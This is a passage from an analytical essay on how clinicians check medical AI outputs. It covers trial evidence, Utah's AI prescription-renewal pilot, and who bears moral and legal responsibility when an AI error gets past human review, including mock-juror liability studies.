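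The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each.

This is encouraging, but the overall score does not show why the physicians improved. They may have caught more errors (a higher d), accepted more of the sound advice (a lower f), or both. A hospital whose software is rarely wrong would need to know which, because a small change in f matters more there than a large change in d. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the reminder, since the treatment group saw both.

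The trial also tested models as checkers under favorable conditions, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and none of the three models had produced them. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own errors, and the other two models might be wrong in the same way. Errors the models shared would get an orange or green light, and a doctor who had learned to rely on the colors might read them less carefully than she would with no light at all.

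### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

A hospital can go further and send clinicians only the outputs in which the software has low confidence. This raises the error rate among the cases they review. Suppose software makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 12 of them are among the 100 outputs with the lowest confidence. If the clinician from the first example reviewed only those 100, she would correct about five errors and introduce about two. If she reviewed all 1,000, she would correct eight and introduce 20.

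Reviewing only the less confident diagnoses helps only if the confidence threshold separates likely errors from likely correct answers. GPT-6 Sol's threshold does this fairly well on difficult published cases, where about 39% of its less confident diagnoses were wrong, compared with 9% of its confident ones. By this clinician's figures, though, a 9% error rate still makes the confident diagnoses worth reviewing. Skipping their review makes sense only for software that is much more reliable when confident. The cases the software is unsure about are also likely to be hard for people, so the clinician may correct fewer than 40% of the errors in them.

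Referral also gives her more time for each case. With two hours a day, she can spend 72 seconds on each of 100 outputs, or six minutes on each if the software refers only 20. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took more than ten minutes per case, so a hospital that allows one minute should not expect their results. Protected time may still achieve little if she has nothing to check the output against. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment abandoned correct judgments just as often without a countdown as with one.

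### Drafts that need less editing

Clinicians also spend time on changes unrelated to errors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system. The researchers built a tool that compares AI drafts with the replies physicians write. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

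In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI's draft reply suggested that the medication might call for changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. A reader who checked the draft only for false statements could easily have approved it. The physician had to think about what she would have asked without a draft.

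The researchers warn that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, but they have not yet measured the time. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft would substantially benefit physicians only if they had to edit less than 30% of it.

Adapting models that draft physicians' replies to how each physician writes improved accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%, according to Dartmouth. The drop in editing doesn't by itself show that the drafts contained fewer errors, because doctors also edit replies to shorten them or make them warmer. Personalized drafts could improve checking if doctors spend the time they save on the medical content, but a doctor may also have less reason to read a draft closely if it already sounds like her.

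### Measuring whether checking works

A hospital can use an audit to check whether its clinicians meet the condition, but reviewing only complaints and overrides will miss the errors that clinicians accepted. The hospital needs a random sample of outputs, including those that clinicians left alone, and a specialist who decides on the right answer without seeing the software's or the clinician's answer. Comparing the three answers across the sample gives e, d and f.

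If errors are rare, the sample will contain too few to estimate d. Hospitals could then plant some, as Biro's and Qazi's teams did. Airports routinely do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which tests the screeners and gives them a reason to stay alert. In a hospital, the system would have to reveal each planted error as soon as the clinician signed, before it could affect a patient.

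### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI service that would eventually renew most prescriptions without individual review. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 through a chatbot from the company Doctronic. State officials waived some laws to allow this, under a program for companies with promising technology. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reports that the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about her medicines and medical history, and finds the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers her to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

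The list of about 190 drugs includes blood thinners, psychiatric medicines and birth control. The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems.

Human review is due to shrink in stages. Doctronic's physicians approve the first 250 renewals before they go to a pharmacy, review the next 1,000 afterward, and will later check only random samples. Published accounts differ. Medical Economics (2026) reports 250 renewals in each drug class, while Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes 250 patients. This difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would be little more than one per drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes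 the second stage as a 10% sample.

Even 250 reviews in a class can't rule out rare disasters. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously dangerous, the first 250 would have a 78% chance of including none.

Seven months into Utah's AI prescribing pilot, physicians were still approving every prescription renewal, so the results so far are for AI with physician review. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. A second physician reviewed those cases, and at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals.

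The 97% agreement rate is generous because Doctronic asked for a second opinion only when the first physician had objected, which could raise the rate but never lower it. A second review of the approved renewals would probably have produced some new objections. The reviewers also worked for the company, which benefits if the pilot moves on to the next stage.

Suppose 3% of the recommended renewals were wrong. A clinician who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs would then introduce more errors than they corrected. Their review could still do more good than harm if the errors they corrected were more serious. A renewed blood thinner can be dangerous for a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer, while a needless query usually causes a short delay. But a delay can also do harm, for example if a patient runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting.

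Physicians judged 31% of the system's own referrals overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians' time, but it would also let some harder cases through without review. The state has said it is in no hurry. Utah has also made the task safer by removing several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

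Later figures cover January to September. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), drawing on an investigation published by the radio station KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. This share is much lower than 72%, perhaps because many requests ended before the system made a recommendation. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern, which would be about 2% of 600. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

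About three months in, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. According to Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance. The company itself also reports no adverse events. But a doctor was approving every renewal, so we would expect few serious incidents whether or not the AI was safe by itself.

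In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that renewing a prescription means reassessing the patient, including checking for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Utah has kept the pilot going and is adding others. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state authorized an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes plans for outside evaluation.

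Adding reviewers will not help much if they have only the information the AI had. Doctronic's physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information the chatbot had gathered. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires blood tests for safe use. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of their *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in public materials showing that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. If it cannot, they point out, its rules cannot escalate a case based on that information.

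In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. It weighed the advantages of access against the information that prescribers normally have when they renew a drug. This is a fair comparison, since a busy doctor may also approve a renewal without opening the record. But the case for access is stronger for the audits, because a reviewer with the patient's latest thyroid result could find a wrong dose that the chatbot's questions had not revealed.

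## Who is morally responsible when an error gets past the check?

A physician in Utah who approves a dangerous prescription renewal makes the final decision, but Doctronic decides what information she sees beforehand. When control is divided like this, it is hard to say who is to blame if a patient is harmed. Some writers blame the clinician, some the developer or the hospital, and some all three, while others conclude that nobody is responsible.

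Suppose the endocrinologist with the thyroid tool accepts its flag although she thinks the nodule is a benign cyst. The biopsy is inconclusive, a surgeon removes half of the patient's thyroid, and the laboratory finds no cancer. The patient has a scar, may need hormone tablets for life, and wants to know whose fault this was.

### The clinician made the final decision

Smith and colleagues reject the argument for holding the clinician responsible, but they state it fairly. The argument goes that many people and devices may supply information, but the clinician in charge collates it, judges it and decides. Spotting bad advice is part of her job, so she is responsible if she acts on it. This is why a doctor can't excuse a wrong prescription by saying that a junior colleague suggested it.

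The argument assumes that the endocrinologist can recognize bad advice. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumor is malignant. Software with a better record than his classifies the tumor as benign with high confidence. He may have disagreed with the software several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The patient dies of cancer. Without the software, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgment and been right, but deferring was reasonable given what he knew. The endocrinologist has the same excuse only if she had comparable evidence about the thyroid tool.

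Verdicchio and Perin argue that a doctor may rely on software whose quality the developer has certified, unless there are clear signs of trouble. They base this on what they call the principle of confidence, which holds that people in shared activities such as driving or surgery may normally trust others to do their part without constantly checking on them. The doctor may not rely on the software if, for example, its outputs suddenly look very different from those she is used to, or she is using it for something it was never authorized to do. In such cases, they say, she has a "duty to contradict" it. If she misses an error, her responsibility depends on whether she could have recognized it and how recklessly she acted.

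The endocrinologist does badly on this test because her own examination was a clear sign that the flag might be wrong. But Verdicchio and Perin add an exception for opaque software. They consider confidence in it imprudent and think the doctor should reach her diagnosis independently, even without any sign of a malfunction. Most image-reading software is opaque, so the exception also leaves most other doctors with little protection from blame. Lang's radiologist would have had to set aside software that was right more often than he was, which seems a poor way to protect patients. The test works better without the exception, so that a doctor is to blame only if she had reason at the time to doubt that particular output.

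### The moral crumple zone

The person nearest to an accident often gets more blame than her control over it justifies. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the indirect reading the operators used was misleading. The pipe where the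 trouble began had been causing problems for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but she objects that the public looked no further. The official explanation of the London screening error also went no further than the human reviewer. Elish studied too few accidents to show how often this happens. A clinician is in a crumple zone only if she gets more blame than her control warrants, and a doctor who had ample time and information but used neither would deserve the blame.

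Toro-Tobon and colleagues have a similar worry about the "clinician in the loop." They think it shifts responsibility from developers to doctors, who in effect have to guarantee the safety of products they did not design. The approach comes from engineering and is meant to keep patients safe while letting hospitals adopt new systems quickly. But it assumes that clinicians who are already at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably find errors in opaque software.

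According to *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), regulators can review a product centrally and hospitals can test it locally, but much of the work of making sure it is safe still falls by default to the individual clinician.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right about where the burden falls, but that doesn't make developers less responsible, because giving doctors a new duty does not cancel anyone else's. If a company knows that doctors catch only a third of its product's errors, it can't escape responsibility for the rest by adding a line about clinician review to the instructions. Clinician review does change who has to face the patient, and often who suffers afterward. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians often feel responsible for errors that lay with their organization. Some of these "second victims" develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and some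 kill themselves. Learning from an error can help a clinician cope, but she can learn little from one that nobody can explain.

### The developer could have known the tool's limits

Smith and colleagues think developers bear too little responsibility. They quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson, the company's system for ranking cancer treatments, "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do." Yet companies sell such systems in order to influence what doctors do. Smith and colleagues conclude that the companies owe patients a duty of care, as doctors do.

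Smith and colleagues decide who is responsible for a harm by asking whether someone acted freely and whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. These questions resemble the control and epistemic conditions, but they ask them about the decision to sell the software instead of about each output. Nobody forces a company to sell diagnostic software. The company can't predict which outputs will be wrong, but it can predict that some will be, and that doctors will unwittingly accept some of those. A warning to double-check everything transfers only part of the responsibility to doctors, because the company knows they are imperfect checkers.

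On this argument alone, developers would be to blame for too much. Lang and colleagues mention a contrast dye that causes severe reactions in a small percentage of patients. Its manufacturer can foresee those reactions, but few people would blame it for each one if it had tested the dye, published the risk and sold a product that did more good than harm. A developer is to blame only if it also failed to take a reasonable step, such as testing the thyroid tool on cysts or fixing a fault that users had reported.

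It can also be hard to say who the developer is. Verdicchio and Perin list the people whose work could make software miss an abnormality in a brain scan. These include the makers of the scanner and of the program that cleans up its images, the managers of the reference atlas used to scale the images, the researchers who decided what to measure, and the programmers. With deep learning, the list also includes the people who chose the network's settings and those who supplied its training data. Smith and colleagues think it would be nearly impossible to trace a harmful recommendation to one technologist, so they would hold the company responsible as a group. A patient can usually get an explanation or compensation from the company without knowing which programmer was at fault.

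### The hospital chose the tool and set the workload

The hospital has more control over checking than anyone else. It buys the tool, decides how many patients the endocrinologist sees in a morning and can switch the tool off. It also has the results of thousands of patients, while she knows only those of her own patients, so it can more easily find out how often the tool wrongly flags cysts. Habli and colleagues note that a clinician's choice to follow software depends partly on her workload and on how much she has come to rely on automation. Hospital managers are in a similar position to those at Three Mile Island, who created the conditions in which the operators had to act.

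HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a summary of a *Lancet* article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, says that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to "superficial reviews and cursory approvals." If managers know this and still give reviewers only a minute per case, they have accepted that many errors will get through.

The managers could reply that they don't control everything either. They may have no say over their budget, there may be too few endocrinologists to hire, and they know even less than the doctors about how the software works. If they had refused to buy the tool, some cancers might have gone unnoticed. These are good reasons not to blame them for every error, especially at a small clinic where nobody can test software. But a hospital can count false alarms without understanding a neural network. If it can't provide the checking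 that a tool needs, it can restrict the tool's use or do without it.

### Blaming the software

Babushkina objects that blaming an error on the AI alone, as staff may be tempted to do, hides the mistakes of the people involved. She sees a particular risk when a company presents its software as the diagnostician, because doctors may then feel excluded from the decision and lose their sense of responsibility for it.

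People can also escape blame by calling the harm an accident. Babushkina reserves that word for harm that was nobody's fault and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. If the doctor ignored available information about a tool's limits, the harm was not an accident, and Babushkina suggests that the doctor's failure might count as negligence. She also thinks there is good reason to treat a developer's failure to estimate or communicate those limits as a breach of responsible design.

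This is a lot to expect of doctors, and Babushkina concedes that AI users often do not get the information in an adequate form. A doctor who could have learned the error rate for cysts only by searching a 90-page technical file has a much better excuse than one who ignored a warning on her screen.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes a patient comes to harm even though everyone has done what others could reasonably ask of them. The modern debate about such cases goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that it would be wrong to hold either of them responsible for a machine that learns, because neither can predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility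 cannot close.

Lang and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises: people often cannot control or predict the behavior of machines that learn and adapt by themselves, and a person can be responsible for what a machine does only if she can sufficiently control and predict it.

Much of the debate that followed concerned autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. In 2020 Habli and colleagues made a similar argument about treating sepsis, concluding that nobody robustly meets both conditions for the AI Clinician's decisions. Lang and colleagues then divided the gap created by opaque medical AI into four:

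| Gap | What it may be impossible to do |
|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee when or for whom the tool will be wrong, and prevent the harm |
| Explanatory | Tell a patient how or why the tool reached its output |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer for a harm that the tool's output has caused |
| Corrective | Stop the same error from happening again |

They derive these gaps from the principle that "ought" implies "can," meaning that a person has a duty only if she can fulfill it. Doctors ordinarily owe their patients all four things. If opaque software makes one of them impossible, it seems nobody owes it anymore.

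For a product like the thyroid tool, these gaps are narrower than they look. Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while in use. *Responsibility beyond design* (Sand, Durán and Jongsma, 2021) says that medical AI did not do this in 2021. If a tool changes only when its developer updates it, the developer can measure how often it fails and on what kinds of nodule, but can't predict which patient it will fail.

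People can partly close the corrective gap too. In 2012 a New York hospital wrongly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis shortly afterward. The hospital then introduced a new discharge policy with extra checklists. Lang and colleagues think the hospital owed this to the boy and his family as well as to future patients, and they doubt that anyone can correct an opaque tool in the same way. But a hospital can stop using a tool on cysts without knowing why the tool flags them.

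The premise about responsibility is also too strong. A man who lets an unpredictable dog off its leash in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though he couldn't have said what the dog would do, because he was at fault for letting it loose. Similarly, Lang and colleagues hold that clinicians and hospitals are not responsible for an opaque tool's outputs, but are responsible for choosing to rely on it. They add that refusing to use the tool is also a choice, because it leaves patients exposed to human error and bias.

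### Does the gap exist?

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, partly because accepted standards already allow for some errors. Buyers of factory goods tolerate a small share of defects, and if software diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5% of the time, people might regard the other 2.5% as a tolerable risk that wrongs nobody. On this view, a doctor who follows software that her profession has tested and adopted has met the standard of care.

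Ezio Di Nucci holds that whoever delegates a task to software remains responsible for the result. If doctors use a program to run a lottery for scarce equipment, they are as responsible for the outcome as if they had allocated it by throwing darts at a board.

Lang and colleagues reply that the appeal to standards assumes, rather than proves, that meeting the accepted standard is morally good enough. Against Di Nucci, they say that their radiologist did more than hand over a task, because he weighed the software's opinion against his own. They find it strange that he should bear all the blame for a joint decision just because software can't bear any.

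Daniel Tigard's argument that there is no gap is more persuasive. As Sand and colleagues summarize it, he stresses that "responsibility" has several meanings and suggests that one of them, answerability, remains if we look at how people interact with the machine. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the thyroid operation, but the endocrinologist can still explain why she accepted the flag, and the hospital can explain why it bought the tool.

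In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra argues that some gaps in responsibility may be acceptable. Suppose doctors agreed on how much weight to give an opaque tool's output, and studies showed that patients did at least as well under this method. Experts could then judge whether a doctor had followed it without knowing how the software reached its output. Patients would still sometimes be harmed even when everyone had followed the best possible standards. Mishra compares this to an unavoidable injury from the best available treatment. On this view, it would be backwards to accept worse results for patients just so that there was always someone to blame.

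But a tool that reduces injuries overall could leave more injured patients with nobody to hold responsible. Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients are injured each year, 60 of them through somebody's fault, and a new tool cuts these figures to 70 and 20. Thirty fewer patients are injured, but the number with nobody to blame rises from 40 to 50. Mishra warns that such injuries might also fall more heavily on certain groups. One remedy the thesis discusses is no-fault compensation, which New Zealand and Sweden already use for medical injuries.

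Habli and colleagues want some consensus, before a system goes into use, on how much loss of control and how much uncertainty is acceptable. The gap would then at least be a risk that somebody had openly decided to take.

### Sharing responsibility

Smith and colleagues want clinicians, developers and hospitals to share responsibility. Ideally, these parties would agree on criteria for dividing responsibility for any harm before they used a system. After an incident, each party's share would depend on what it had done. The parties would also plan how to compensate patients, for example through an insurance scheme that pools the risk. Clinicians who had not helped develop the system would test it before anyone relied on it, and publish their findings.

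This fits how the harm usually comes about. The thyroid operation would not have happened without a wrong flag, a hospital that had installed the tool and a doctor who accepted what it showed her. Smith and colleagues argue that it matters who takes the blame even if the patient gets compensation, because a lawsuit hurts a doctor professionally and personally even if her employer pays. A company that bears none of the risk also has no incentive to make its product safer than profit requires.

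Sharing responsibility can also let everyone escape much of the blame, because each party can point to the others. The parties have unequal bargaining power, so a large software company could draft criteria that favor itself, and a small hospital might have to accept them. Smith and colleagues don't say whether patients, who have the most to lose, would help write the criteria.

The idea of shares suits compensation better than blame. If the company pays more of a fixed sum, the hospital pays less, but more blame for one doesn't mean less for the other. When two guards both fall asleep on duty, neither is only half to blame. A developer that hid poor test results would be fully to blame for hiding them, however careless the endocrinologist was. Smith and colleagues also write that each party should carry the weight of its own actions, which describes moral responsibility better than percentages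 do.

Lang and colleagues propose that hospitals, their staff and developers voluntarily share responsibility even when nobody deserves it. Hospitals and their staff would take responsibility for explaining the tool's outputs to patients and answering for harm, and developers for anticipating errors and preventing their return. They would do this by saying things like "it was my fault" even though, strictly speaking, it wasn't. Lang and colleagues think it would be wrong to refuse, because everyone involved knowingly chose a tool that creates gaps in responsibility, but they do not think that anyone who refused would be to blame.

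A company that knowingly sold a clinical AI tool that makes errors, and then refused to help fix them, would seem to deserve blame for refusing. A doctor who says "it was my fault" without believing it misleads her patient. She could instead say that she accepted the tool's flag and is sorry about what followed, and explain what the hospital will now do about it.

### Three versions of the thyroid case

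How much blame the endocrinologist deserves depends on her circumstances. In each of these versions she wrongly accepts the flag, and the patient has the same unnecessary operation.

| Circumstances | Epistemic condition | Control condition | Mainly to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has time and error data | Met | Met | Endocrinologist |
| She has neither | Not met | Weakened | Developer and hospital |
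| The hospital requires a biopsy after every flag | Met | Mostly not met | Hospital |

Suppose she has half an hour and is free to override the tool. The developer has published figures showing that when the tool flags a nodule that a specialist considers a cyst, it is wrong 49 times out of 50. She orders the biopsy without looking at the figures, to protect herself in case the tool is right. The developer tested its product and the hospital gave her time to think, so the blame is nearly all hers. If she had explained the one-in-50 chance of cancer and the patient had chosen the biopsy, the same operation could have followed with nobody to blame.

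Now suppose she has eight minutes and the developer has never tested the tool on cysts. Her knowledge changes most, because she can't tell how much the flag should count against her own examination. She isn't negligent in not knowing this, since she couldn't have learned it from any amount of reading. The shortage of time also weakens her control, but less than it would in an emergency. Thyroid nodules are rarely urgent, so she could have arranged a second scan instead of ordering a biopsy that day, if the hospital had an appointment free.

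Most of the blame therefore shifts to the developer, for selling the tool without finding out how it handles a common kind of nodule, and to the hospital, for buying it without asking. The endocrinologist still bears some, because she had her own reasons to think the nodule was harmless and could have told the patient that she and the tool disagreed.

In the final case, she again has the time and the figures, but the hospital requires her to use the tool. If she only has to run it and consider the result, she can still override it, and she is as much to blame as if the tool were optional. She has less control if the policy requires a biopsy for every patient with a flagged nodule unless a committee approves an exception, because she can't easily act on her knowledge that the flag is probably wrong. Most of the blame then belongs to the managers who adopted the policy, especially if they had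 seen the same figures.

A doctor can also face pressure to use a system without being ordered to. Smith and colleagues imagine that a national advisory body approves a system, the hospital pays for it and expects doctors to use it, the doctor's insurer expects the same, and the patient asks for it. The doctor could still refuse, but refusing would be harder for her than withholding the product would be for the company.

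Even under the strictest policy, the endocrinologist can tell the patient that she thinks the nodule is benign and that the patient may decline the biopsy. If she keeps quiet, she is to blame for that, whatever the hospital required.

### Can a duty to check bind someone who cannot do it reliably?

Sand and colleagues want more attention paid to what doctors should do before an error occurs. They found that a list of ten tasks that trainee radiologists learn to perform without supervision did not explicitly mention technical skills, and they proposed six additions. Doctors should tell patients how uncertain a tool's results are, understand the data it uses and recognize implausible outputs. They should also remember that most tools look for only one disease, keep up their own skills, and monitor the tool's accuracy over time.

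A doctor can do some of this by herself. She should notice if a tool diagnoses prostate cancer from a brain scan, to use Sand's deliberately exaggerated example. But she can't tell a patient about an error rate that nobody has measured, and she can't monitor accuracy on her own. If a tool's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, she would expect four errors in 40 patients instead of two, and chance could easily produce that difference. This duty makes more sense for a hospital.

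Similarly, if "ought" implies "can," the duty to check cannot require a doctor to catch every error. Physicians in Chanda's dermatology experiment usually ended up wrong when the software was wrong, so a doctor who misses such an error often does no worse than a competent colleague would. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may also scrutinize an output less if it confirms what they already suspect. Telling them to try harder is unlikely to change that.

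A doctor can still have a duty to take certain steps. A lifeguard can't guarantee that nobody will drown, but he has to watch the water. The endocrinologist can have a duty, if she has time, to look at the scan again, compare the flag with the patient's history and ask a colleague if she is still unsure. If she does all this and misses the error, she has broken no duty. But she is to blame for skipping these steps, even if she would probably have missed the error anyway.

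When she can't take even these steps, she should tell the hospital so, and she should not sign that she has reviewed an output she barely read. This can be risky for a junior doctor whose managers want the clinic to run on time, so managers should not assume that a check is feasible just because nobody has complained.

Being unable to check doesn't excuse people who are to blame for their own ignorance. Lang and colleagues use the philosopher Holly Smith's idea of a "benighting act", a blameworthy earlier choice that leaves a person without the knowledge she later needs. A doctor who skipped the training can't use her ignorance as an excuse, and neither can a hospital that never asked the developer for its test results.

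The hospital also controls most of what makes a check possible. The commentary summarized by Duke Health calls for clinicians to have knowledge of the system, time, and authority. A clinician can learn something about the system by herself, but she depends on her employer for the time and authority. If managers tell a nurse to watch 200 heart monitors at once and she misses an alarm, the managers are mainly at fault for having assigned her so many.

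Managers might not realize how little a check achieves until they test it, for example by planting errors. If their staff miss most of them, the managers can no longer claim they expected the endocrinologist to catch the next error.

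## How do courts, jurors and professional bodies assign liability?

If the thyroid patient sues, a court has to decide who must pay her, which is a narrower question than who deserves blame. She can claim that somebody was negligent or that the tool was a defective product. The two claims require different proof, and an opaque tool makes some of that proof very hard to get.

### Negligence and defective products

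To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and injured her by doing so. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework as common to the United States and Germany. In the US, a lay jury usually chooses between experts hired by the two sides, while German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert. In both countries, the test is what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available.

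In a product liability claim, the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but often she doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In most states, the maker of a medical device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient. Telling doctors to double-check every output may therefore reduce a developer's legal liability more than its moral responsibility.

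According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review of the legal and ethical literature, opacity makes it harder to establish what caused an error, and fault could lie with a developer who tested the software poorly. Opacity hinders a claim against the developer much more than one against the doctor. To show that the endocrinologist was careless, the patient needs the clinic's records and testimony from another endocrinologist. A negligence claim against the developer may require its training data, its test results and an expert who can say what a more careful company would have done.

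A patient injured by a software error may lose her case even with good evidence about the software. Suppose experts agree that better training data would have prevented 40 of every 100 such errors, but nobody can tell which 40. Civil courts generally require a patient to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused her injury. The probability for each patient is only 40%, so all 100 would lose, although the developer's carelessness injured 40 of them.

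### What jurors think of a doctor who overrules AI

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have turned to mock jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, he had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died.

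The researchers randomly assigned the participants to five versions. One version didn't mention AI. The others varied whether AI had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| AI also found no bleed, with its error rate | about 33% |
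| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the second case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they also heard the AI's error rate.

AI hurt the radiologist's defense more when it disagreed with him than it helped when it agreed. The drop from 56% to 50% when it agreed could be due to chance. If the drop is real, a radiologist who overrules every flag would face a higher average risk of losing once the AI catches more than about a quarter of the bleeds he misses. The commercial tool in Geneva caught six of the 12 bleeds that trainees missed. But a radiologist who looks again at a flagged spot will often find the bleed, leaving no reason to sue.

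Some of the jurors' severity is justified. A radiologist with a warning on his screen knows more than one without it, so he has less of an excuse. How much less depends on how often such warnings are right. In the earlier example of thyroid nodules, two flags out of three were false, but a juror who hears only that "the software found the cancer" cannot know that.

Bernstein thinks people assume AI "gets everything perfect" and sympathize more with radiologists once they learn otherwise. That would explain why disclosing the AI's error rate helps a radiologist who contradicted the AI, but it is less clear why it should help one who agreed with the AI. Perhaps people who learn that the error rate is low infer that the bleed was hard to see, since good software missed it too.

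Hindsight makes a missed abnormality harder to defend in court. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. If an AI flagged the abnormality, it had in effect been pointed out before the patient came to harm.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarizes a second experiment by the same group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, which used the brain bleed case again with 282 participants. In both versions, AI flagged the scan and the radiologist still missed the bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors said he had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when he had read it once before seeing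 the AI's result and again afterward.

The careful radiologist did both an independent first reading and a second reading, so the experiment can't show which one mattered to jurors. Either way, they gave him credit for effort that didn't help the patient. That fits the view that a doctor's duty is to take certain steps, not to catch every error. But a hospital could require two readings purely for legal protection, without finding out whether they catch errors. The second reading also takes time, which Bettelheim doubts radiologists have.

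### Following advice and giving standard care

The missed-bleed cases do not show what happens when AI recommends something unusual. Legal scholars had worried that doctors would reject good advice if it departed from standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli's group has now repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany.

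Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor consults the hospital's usual AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The system recommends either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and in every version Ella is harmed. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The averages are easiest to read when sorted by the dose Ella received:

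| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

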